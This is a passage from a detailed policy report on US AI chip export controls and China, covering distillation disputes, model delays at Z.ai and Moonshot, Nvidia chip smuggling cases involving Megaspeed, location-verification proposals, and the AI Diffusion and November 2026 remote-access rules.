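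That difference amounts to about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. It supports the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards software they can run and change themselves, but other events at the time, such as the release of a popular model, could have had a similar effect. Jin and colleagues also found that after 2022 Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into making models smaller and cheaper to run. They describe these findings as associations and did not estimate whether the controls made Chinese models better or worse.

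*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that AI benchmark scores rose after each round of restrictions on Nvidia chips. This is weak evidence that the restrictions helped AI progress or did not slow it, because scores were already rising and might have risen faster without the restrictions. The paper proposes further tests of whether developers adapted to the restrictions.

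Developers might be able to make up for missing chips with better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 improvements that Meta and DeepSeek had used in their models and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed with just eight H100 chips, so limits on computing power seem unlikely to stop researchers from finding new methods. But the estimates are minimums, because they leave out failed experiments and often the much larger tests that show whether an idea works at full scale.

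Miller judged in July 2025 that the controls had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality", although they had badly held back China's chipmaking. He thought they might matter more for deployment, meaning how many people a developer can serve. A Tencent executive had warned that chip shortages could slow the adoption of AI, but press reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were sitting unused, partly because inexperienced state-owned firms had built data centres badly.

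Extra chips could make a large difference to a developer that used them well. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the American research institute IAPS, calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200 chips. Benchmarks do not capture the loss of such capacity, because they measure what a model can do rather than how many people can use it.

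### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model that someone else paid to train, without seeing that model's weights. The developer sends questions to the stronger model, the "teacher", and collects the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the "student", to make similar answers more likely. Worked solutions are especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

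DeepSeek demonstrated the benefit with its own R1 model in January 2025. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, that model solved only 47%.

#### Accusations and replies

AI developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. According to *Moonshot reportedly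 turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September, and OpenAI said that users linked to the company had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It found signs of a wider practice and reported that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

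During the peer review of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages that may have contained text written by other companies' AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called American accusations of industrial-scale copying baseless. Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked in November about its use of Google and Meta models.

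The accusations are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the account records, and they compete with the companies they accuse. A large number of exchanges does not prove that a developer trained on them, since programmers also use Claude for ordinary work. The weak hacking results fit the accusation against Moonshot, as The Decoder suggests. American developers block many requests for attack code, so a model that had learned much from their models' answers would have had fewer examples to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into training its model for hacking than for programming and office work.

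#### What developers and officials have done

OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and it requires identity checks for access to some models. Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. It also monitors accounts for signs of distillation, closes those it suspects and shares information with other AI companies. These measures seem to have had some effect. Someone familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that they had slowed the company's work and that it had started distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead.

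The law is less useful against distillation, which is not illegal in itself. A company that breaks a developer's terms of service may be in breach of contract, but an American court's judgment would be hard to enforce in China. US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Copyright is a weak basis for such a claim, though, because American law protects only works by human authors.

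In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with AI companies and look for ways to hold the organisations accountable. He later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill that would require officials to identify foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models and would allow sanctions against them.

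Another option is to add companies to the Entity List. BIS added Z.ai in January 2025, saying that the company was helping to modernise China's military. On 24 November 2026 it added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba because of the risk that AI chips would be diverted, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Neither company was listed for distillation. Listing a company for distillation would make it harder for it to get American chips, but would not by itself stop it from sending questions to an American model.

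#### Does it cancel out the chip controls?

Distillation weakens the controls because it gives a Chinese developer some of the results of American computing power without the chips. The teacher model runs on American companies' hardware, and its outputs spare the student model's developer much of the trial and error needed to find good solutions.

Training on the answers themselves takes little computing power. Suppose each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic tied to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, for a total of 46 billion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Moonshot's older K2 model uses 32 billion parameters at a time, so the calculation would be:

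6 × 32 billion × 46 billion ≈ 8.8 × 10²¹ operations

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train K2 Thinking, almost 500 times as many as the exchanges would take. The length of each exchange is a guess, but even exchanges ten times as long would take only about 2% of the training total.

The other 98% is the reason distillation can't replace chips. The developer must first train a large model that can learn from the answers, then improve it with more training and test whether each change worked. It also needs chips to serve its customers. It can copy only abilities that an American company has already released, so a developer that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind. The best Chinese developers also do original research and could surpass the American models they distill in some areas.

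### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Chinese developers now face restrictions on both distillation and rented chips. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date, Reuters reported on 26 November. A Reuters source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said new limits on overseas computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

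Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. It depends on that access more than Z.ai does, which has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, summarises an account from The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3. Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

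All of Reuters' sources are unnamed, and the Chinese companies have reasons both to exaggerate their difficulties and to hide them. A developer that blames Washington for a late model avoids blaming its own engineers, and may have a better case for scarce Chinese chips or state support. But it also wants investors and customers to believe that its next model is on the way. American developers benefit from reports that their safeguards work.

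The new rule took effect on 19 November, only a week before the report, so it can hardly have caused much of the delay to GLM-5.5 up to then. Large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. The yearlong interval at Moonshot is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of overseas access, whereas the rule requires licences only above a certain amount of computing power.

On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters.

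The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives a bleak account of the combined pressure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months, only slightly more than CAISI measured in April. Moonshot's next release will be a better guide. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so K4 would normally follow in January 2027. Reuters' sources suggest that losing all overseas computing power would delay it until about mid-2027.

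## Who is responsible when chips are smuggled?

Chinese developers that cannot lawfully buy or rent the Nvidia chips they want can still get some from smugglers. Anyone who ships a controlled chip to China without a licence, or knowingly helps someone do so, breaks American law. It is harder to say how much responsibility falls on the companies that designed the chip and first sold it.

### The route to China

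Nvidia seldom sells chips to the company that will use them. It sells to server makers, which sell the finished computers to data-centre operators (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Resellers often stand in between. Any buyer along the way can divert the chips, and Nvidia takes part only in the first sale.

In a typical case, a firm in a country such as Malaysia orders servers and declares that it will use them there. It then sends them on to China under a false description. Some of these firms exist only on paper. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that followed much the same route, with shell companies and false paperwork.

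A real data-centre operator is harder to catch, because it has buildings, customers and a plausible need for thousands of chips. It may run some of the servers itself and send the rest to China. It may also rent computing power to Chinese companies over a network, which was generally lawful until November 2026. So having Chinese customers does not show that a cloud company in Singapore has smuggled anything.

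### What a seller has to know

An exporter that ships controlled chips without the required licence commits a civil violation even if it made an honest mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction. A criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter broke the law wilfully and carries up to 20 years in prison.

Someone other than Nvidia usually makes the illegal export. Suppose Nvidia lawfully sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, and one of the server maker's customers later sends them to Shenzhen. Nvidia is liable only if it knew about the diversion or helped to cause it. Under BIS rules, a company may not sell or service controlled goods with "knowledge" that someone has broken the rules or is about to. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur, and officials can infer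 it if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

A seller may normally rely on what its customer tells it, but if there are warning signs, it must look into them before going ahead. In May 2025 BIS published a list of warning signs for AI chips. They include a buyer that never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, and a data centre that cannot show it has the electricity and cooling to run what it has ordered.

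Two earlier cases show how the criminal and civil standards differ. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million. Its employees in China had known that one customer was a front for a Chinese military university, and their knowledge counted against the company. The disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 to settle a civil case over supplying Huawei, in which BIS did not have to show that Seagate had meant to break the law.

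### How many chips?

The best-known estimate is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Nobody records smuggled chips, so they inferred the number from scattered evidence such as press reports. The range is so wide that the median is better read as a rough guide to scale than as a count. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for 1.7 data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger.

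In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. The report drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews.

The largest court case concerns an alleged plan to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. Customs records analysed by Bloomberg show at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including roughly 136,000 GPUs, going to the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*. That works out at about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 GPUs, and the *Financial Times*' $1 billion about 30,000.

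Both numbers fit within the think tank's range, although they cover different periods, may partly overlap, and rest on the assumption that different types of servers cost the same. Prosecutors also know only about the schemes they discover. Probably at least tens of thousands of chips reach China in a typical year, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

### Who has gone to court

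The first big guilty plea came in Texas in October 2025, when Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. The case involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. A future licence would not have helped Hsu, because he had already exported the chips without one.

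In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, one of their companies, Janford Realtor, never took part in a property deal. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

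The $2.5 billion case began in New York the same month. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, whom prosecutors describe as a sales manager; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. In October, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun had pleaded guilty. As of 8 December, Liaw was awaiting trial and Chang was a fugitive.

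Visiting a warehouse may prove little. For example, the conspirators allegedly showed American inspectors "dummy" replicas after the real servers had gone to China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Prosecutors have trouble reaching people abroad, and other governments do not necessarily enforce American export rules. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to server makers, the alleged victims, about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In a separate case in New York, prosecutors allege that a server maker's co-founder took part in a smuggling scheme.

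### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in 2023, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. US officials began investigating it in May 2024, and a year later they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, according to ChinaTechNews's summary of a government statement.

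On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a new defendant to the New York case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive. They allege that he paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, used his own companies to hide who had ordered them, and arranged their shipment to China. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The department also says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

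This was the Trump administration's most definitive allegation against Megaspeed so far, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). But Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and has denied wrongdoing, The Business Times reports. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Prosecutors have yet to prove the indictment's allegations at trial.

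#### Nvidia's account of its sales

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Bloomberg's reporting raises several doubts about Nvidia's account, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, sets out:

| Nvidia's account | What Bloomberg found |
|---|---|
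| It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. | Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. |
| It gave US officials a count of the chips that its partners had sold to Megaspeed. | The count was 50,000 too low. |
| It told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. | Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. |

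The GB300, a Blackwell product, went on sale in quantity only after June 2025, so the November imports are unlikely to have been old stock. Server makers may have sold Megaspeed the machines without Nvidia's approval, in which case the ban was real but badly enforced. Imports into Malaysia also do not prove that the chips were diverted to China. The missing 50,000 chips matter more in deciding who is responsible, because officials can't trace chips that a seller has left out of its count.

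In November 2025 Nvidia also told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. It said it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed, and was told it did not. If that is right, officials who had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year left Nvidia to decide whether to keep selling to it. They may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, but this let Megaspeed keep buying from anyone willing to sell.

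BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, in the same rule that listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four departments had wanted the listing for months but "commerce has the pen". Axios reported that he had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay, which the Commerce Department denies. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule without stating that any took place. BIS can list a company on much weaker evidence than a criminal court would require, which makes the long wait harder to explain.

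### What Jensen Huang has said

In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", pointing out that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket. Around the same time Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales". Also in May, the US government formally asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. In December 2025 Nvidia still called one account of large-scale smuggling "farfetched", though it said it followed up every tip.

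Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Forlini reports that he said he did, "regretfully", believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. The weight of a server had never been a strong argument, since freight companies move far heavier goods every day. The Texas guilty plea had also already contradicted the claim that nobody was diverting chips.

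Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes during a site visit, so Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sell list. He dated this to July 2025, a month later than the government and Nvidia do. He also said that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer".

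Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in his prepared statement that the company did not knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia's responsibility depends largely on what counts as "knowingly". A customer's refusal to open boxes is a clear warning sign. If Nvidia stopped selling after that, it did what the rules require. If it kept supplying Megaspeed through partners, or had ignored earlier signs, prosecutors could argue that it deliberately avoided learning the facts. Public evidence does not yet show which of these happened.

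#### When Huang learned of the ban

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told two House committees under oath on 1 December that he had learned of the Megaspeed ban "quite a bit later". Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). One of them may be misremembering. The committees' Republican chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" and counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" in his interview, according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

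The contradiction matters more for Huang, the chief executive, than for Nvidia, because what Teter and the compliance staff knew can count as the company's knowledge whether or not they told Huang.

Officials and lawmakers also regard Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation) as a security matter, because some US officials believe she has ties to Chinese intelligence. He has said that the relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, which means it continued after the sales ban. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said that his security clearance obliged him to report it. He replied that his lawyers had advised him not to. House staff asked whether Alice Huang could have had access to his devices, and he agreed that she had at times been in a room with them while he was asleep or elsewhere. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*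 (2026), he does not believe that she is a Chinese asset and says the government never warned him about her. China has denied the espionage claims. No public statement by the officials shows that the relationship led to a sale or a leak.

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after Huang admitted the relationship. He left the company on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS filed its rule listing Megaspeed. An investor has since sued the board over his return. The Senate committee has told Nvidia to preserve its records on Megaspeed, and Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

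### Checking where a chip is

Paperwork and inspections depend on people telling the truth, whereas location verification would check the location of the chip itself, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Brass and Aarne describe the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the research institute IAPS.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The distance to the chip can then be no greater than:

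maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in mainland China. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

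Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in Shanghai or only that the network is busy. The method therefore works best for an honest owner who wants to prove that a chip is where it should be. It is less useful near a border. Hanoi, for example, is so close to China that an ordinary network delay would make the two locations impossible to tell apart.

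A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet. The seller would then know that something might be wrong, but not where the chip had gone, and someone would still have to investigate. A skilled attacker might extract the secret key and use it to answer from another machine, though doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive. Checking a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, so a Chinese company renting servers in Malaysia would pass the test.

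The method does address the trick alleged in the New York case, because a dummy server might fool an inspector but has no chip to sign the reply.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House included it in its final version of the defense bill after Huang's testimony. As introduced, it contains these requirements:

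- Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would have to require some form of location verification on controlled AI chips, and on products containing them, before they go abroad.
- Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved from its declared location, gone to an unauthorised user or undergone tampering.
- The Commerce and Defense departments would study further protections against misuse, which Commerce could then require.

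The reporting duty would shift some responsibility back to licence holders, who could no longer treat a chip they knew was missing as purely the customer's problem. But they would have to act only when they received a report, and the verification requirement would not cover chips exported before the rule took effect.

#### Would it make chips less secure?

In an August 2025 post on Nvidia's blog, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building "backdoors" or "kill switches" into chips. He said they would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and few customers wanted it.

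Supporters reply that measuring a delay is much less intrusive. The delay shows roughly where the chip is, and the server does not have to read the owner's data or be able to switch anything off. The bill as introduced does not explicitly require a kill switch. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who backs location checks, has said that Nvidia's chips already contain much of the necessary technology.

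Reber's warning applies more strongly to remote shutdown than to a signed reply. Still, any compulsory feature adds code that attackers can study, and a database showing where the world's AI chips are would be worth stealing. The bill also allows for stricter requirements later, so customers cannot be sure that they will only have to accept a location check.

Nvidia already had some evidence for its point about trust. When Chinese regulators questioned the company in July 2025 about alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, they cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy from Huawei, so it is hard to tell whether the concern was genuine or a pretext for discouraging purchases, but either way the proposal gave Chinese officials an argument against an American product.

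Reuters reported that by December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The software is optional for customers, and Nvidia says it has no kill switch. The company had therefore accepted that locating chips this way was technically possible, but it still opposed any requirement to build in controls that customers could not refuse. The software can help honest data-centre operators keep track of their chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

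## How far should the rules reach into other countries?

Smugglers depend on countries where buyers can get AI chips without a licence. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to leave very few such countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence worldwide by default, with exceptions for buyers that the US government trusted.

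### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | Capped |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

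Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the cap as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's cap by reaching a security agreement with Washington.

Small orders were exempt, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H200s) per buyer each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Large cloud companies could apply to become trusted operators and build outside the caps, but each operator could place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one capped country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

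Officials wanted the computing power behind the most advanced models to stay in the United States and allied countries, although the Gulf states could offer developers cheap energy and plenty of money. A cap also limited how much computing power smugglers and Chinese renters could obtain in any one place, even if nobody caught them. BIS said the aim was a "trusted technology ecosystem", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

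Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and accused the administration of trying to rig the market. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote that it would be one of the most destructive rules ever for the American technology industry and would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Three months earlier, Oracle, which runs a large cloud business, had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a capped country. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed out a major change without proper consultation, days before a new president took office. European officials feared losing access to chips, since only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier.

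Companies disagreed about the rule. Anthropic supported it and asked the government to shrink the exemption for small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many buyers.

Glueck's warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short term. Huawei still can't meet demand at home, so it could hardly have supplied dozens of capped countries in 2025. The diplomatic objection was stronger, because the rule treated Poland and Israel as less trustworthy than Ireland.

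On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement but left the old text in its regulations, and companies were unsure for the next 18 months which parts still applied. In February 2026 it sent a new rule on the subject to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November without setting new worldwide caps.

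### Selling American AI abroad

President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS dropped the rule. Nvidia announced there that it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company. Two days later he was in Abu Dhabi to announce a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, with OpenAI and Oracle among the partners for the first gigawatt. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country about 50,000 in total through 2027, or twice that with a security agreement.

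Under Washington's conditions, the Emirates agreed to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent diversion. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the Gulf data centres.

Both Gulf countries are on the government's list of missile-technology concerns, so sellers still needed licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave the two local companies, G42 and Humain, their first large approvals, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Nvidia's published speed for the GB300 gives a TPP of about 60,000, so each approval covered about 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times what the old rule would have allowed a whole country.

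In July 2025 the president also ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and security software, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. The reasoning, which resembles Jensen Huang's argument about China, is that a country building on American technology is less likely to adopt Huawei's.

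Individual deals let Washington ask more of a risky buyer than a general rule could. G42, for example, had used Huawei equipment and agreed to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. But the government published the caps, crude as they were, and has not published the full security terms for the Gulf deals, so outsiders can't tell how strict those terms are or whether anyone enforces them.

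### Why renting was lawful

After October 2023 a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by building a data centre in another country, because the licence requirement applied there too. According to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in third countries to train AI models. Confusion over the half-repealed AI Diffusion Rule later raised doubts about whether the requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

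But the company could still rent computing power, which means sending in data and getting results back while the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in 2009 that this was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. There were exceptions, for instance if the provider knew that the customer was working on weapons of mass destruction. Alibaba therefore needed BIS's permission to put an H200 in its own Singapore data centre but, unless an exception applied, could rent the same chip from a Singaporean company without it.

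This mattered most for Blackwell chips, which the US government has never approved for sale to China, and for developers such as Moonshot that depended on chips abroad.

### The November 2026 rule

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates chips according to who will use them, but does not declare renting to be an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad, or to pass them on within a foreign country, if it knows the data centre will exceed the limit of 12,000,000 in total processing performance for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not banned the business outright.

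At 15,832 TPP per chip, the limit equals about 758 H200s. Nvidia's customers usually install them in servers of eight, so an operator exceeds the limit at 95 servers, or 760 chips. It takes far fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, and an operator needs only three racks to exceed the limit.

A cluster of 757 chips is small for a data centre but not trivial. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months on that many H800s, the chip DeepSeek used, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H200.

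#### Linked sites

A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting a little from each of several data centres. BIS therefore adds together sites that operators have networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Suppose a cloud company has one site in Malaysia and another in Thailand:

| | H200s serving Chinese companies | TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
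| Malaysian site alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| Thai site alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| Both sites, linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

Neither site needs a licence under this test if the company runs them separately, but linked sites count towards one total. An operator with 30 linked sites would cross the threshold with just 26 H200s at each, so Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

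The linking test should work better against training than against use of a finished model. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so training across several sites needs a fast connection between them, and they would probably count as linked. A company that only runs a finished model to answer users' questions can put a copy in each of ten unconnected data centres and keep every site below 12,000,000 TPP.

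Another apparent gap is that the rule, read literally, doesn't reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The rule covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, and the rented chips never leave the United States.

#### What the seller must know

The rule uses the usual legal standard of "knowledge". Chip exporters, foundries and data centres must check who their customers are and whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. US rules often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but this rule does not, so a foreign company can't avoid it by building a chip into its own server.

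The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre operator orders chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, it must get a licence before it crosses the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product to show a user next, because it considered them less of a security threat. This should help Chinese social media companies and online retailers. But the exemption is difficult for the operator to apply, because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model. To rely on it, the operator has to know what its customer is running, and cloud companies normally avoid looking at that.

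#### Five more countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The commerce secretary can add more countries. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), monthly reports are enough for recipients with American headquarters.

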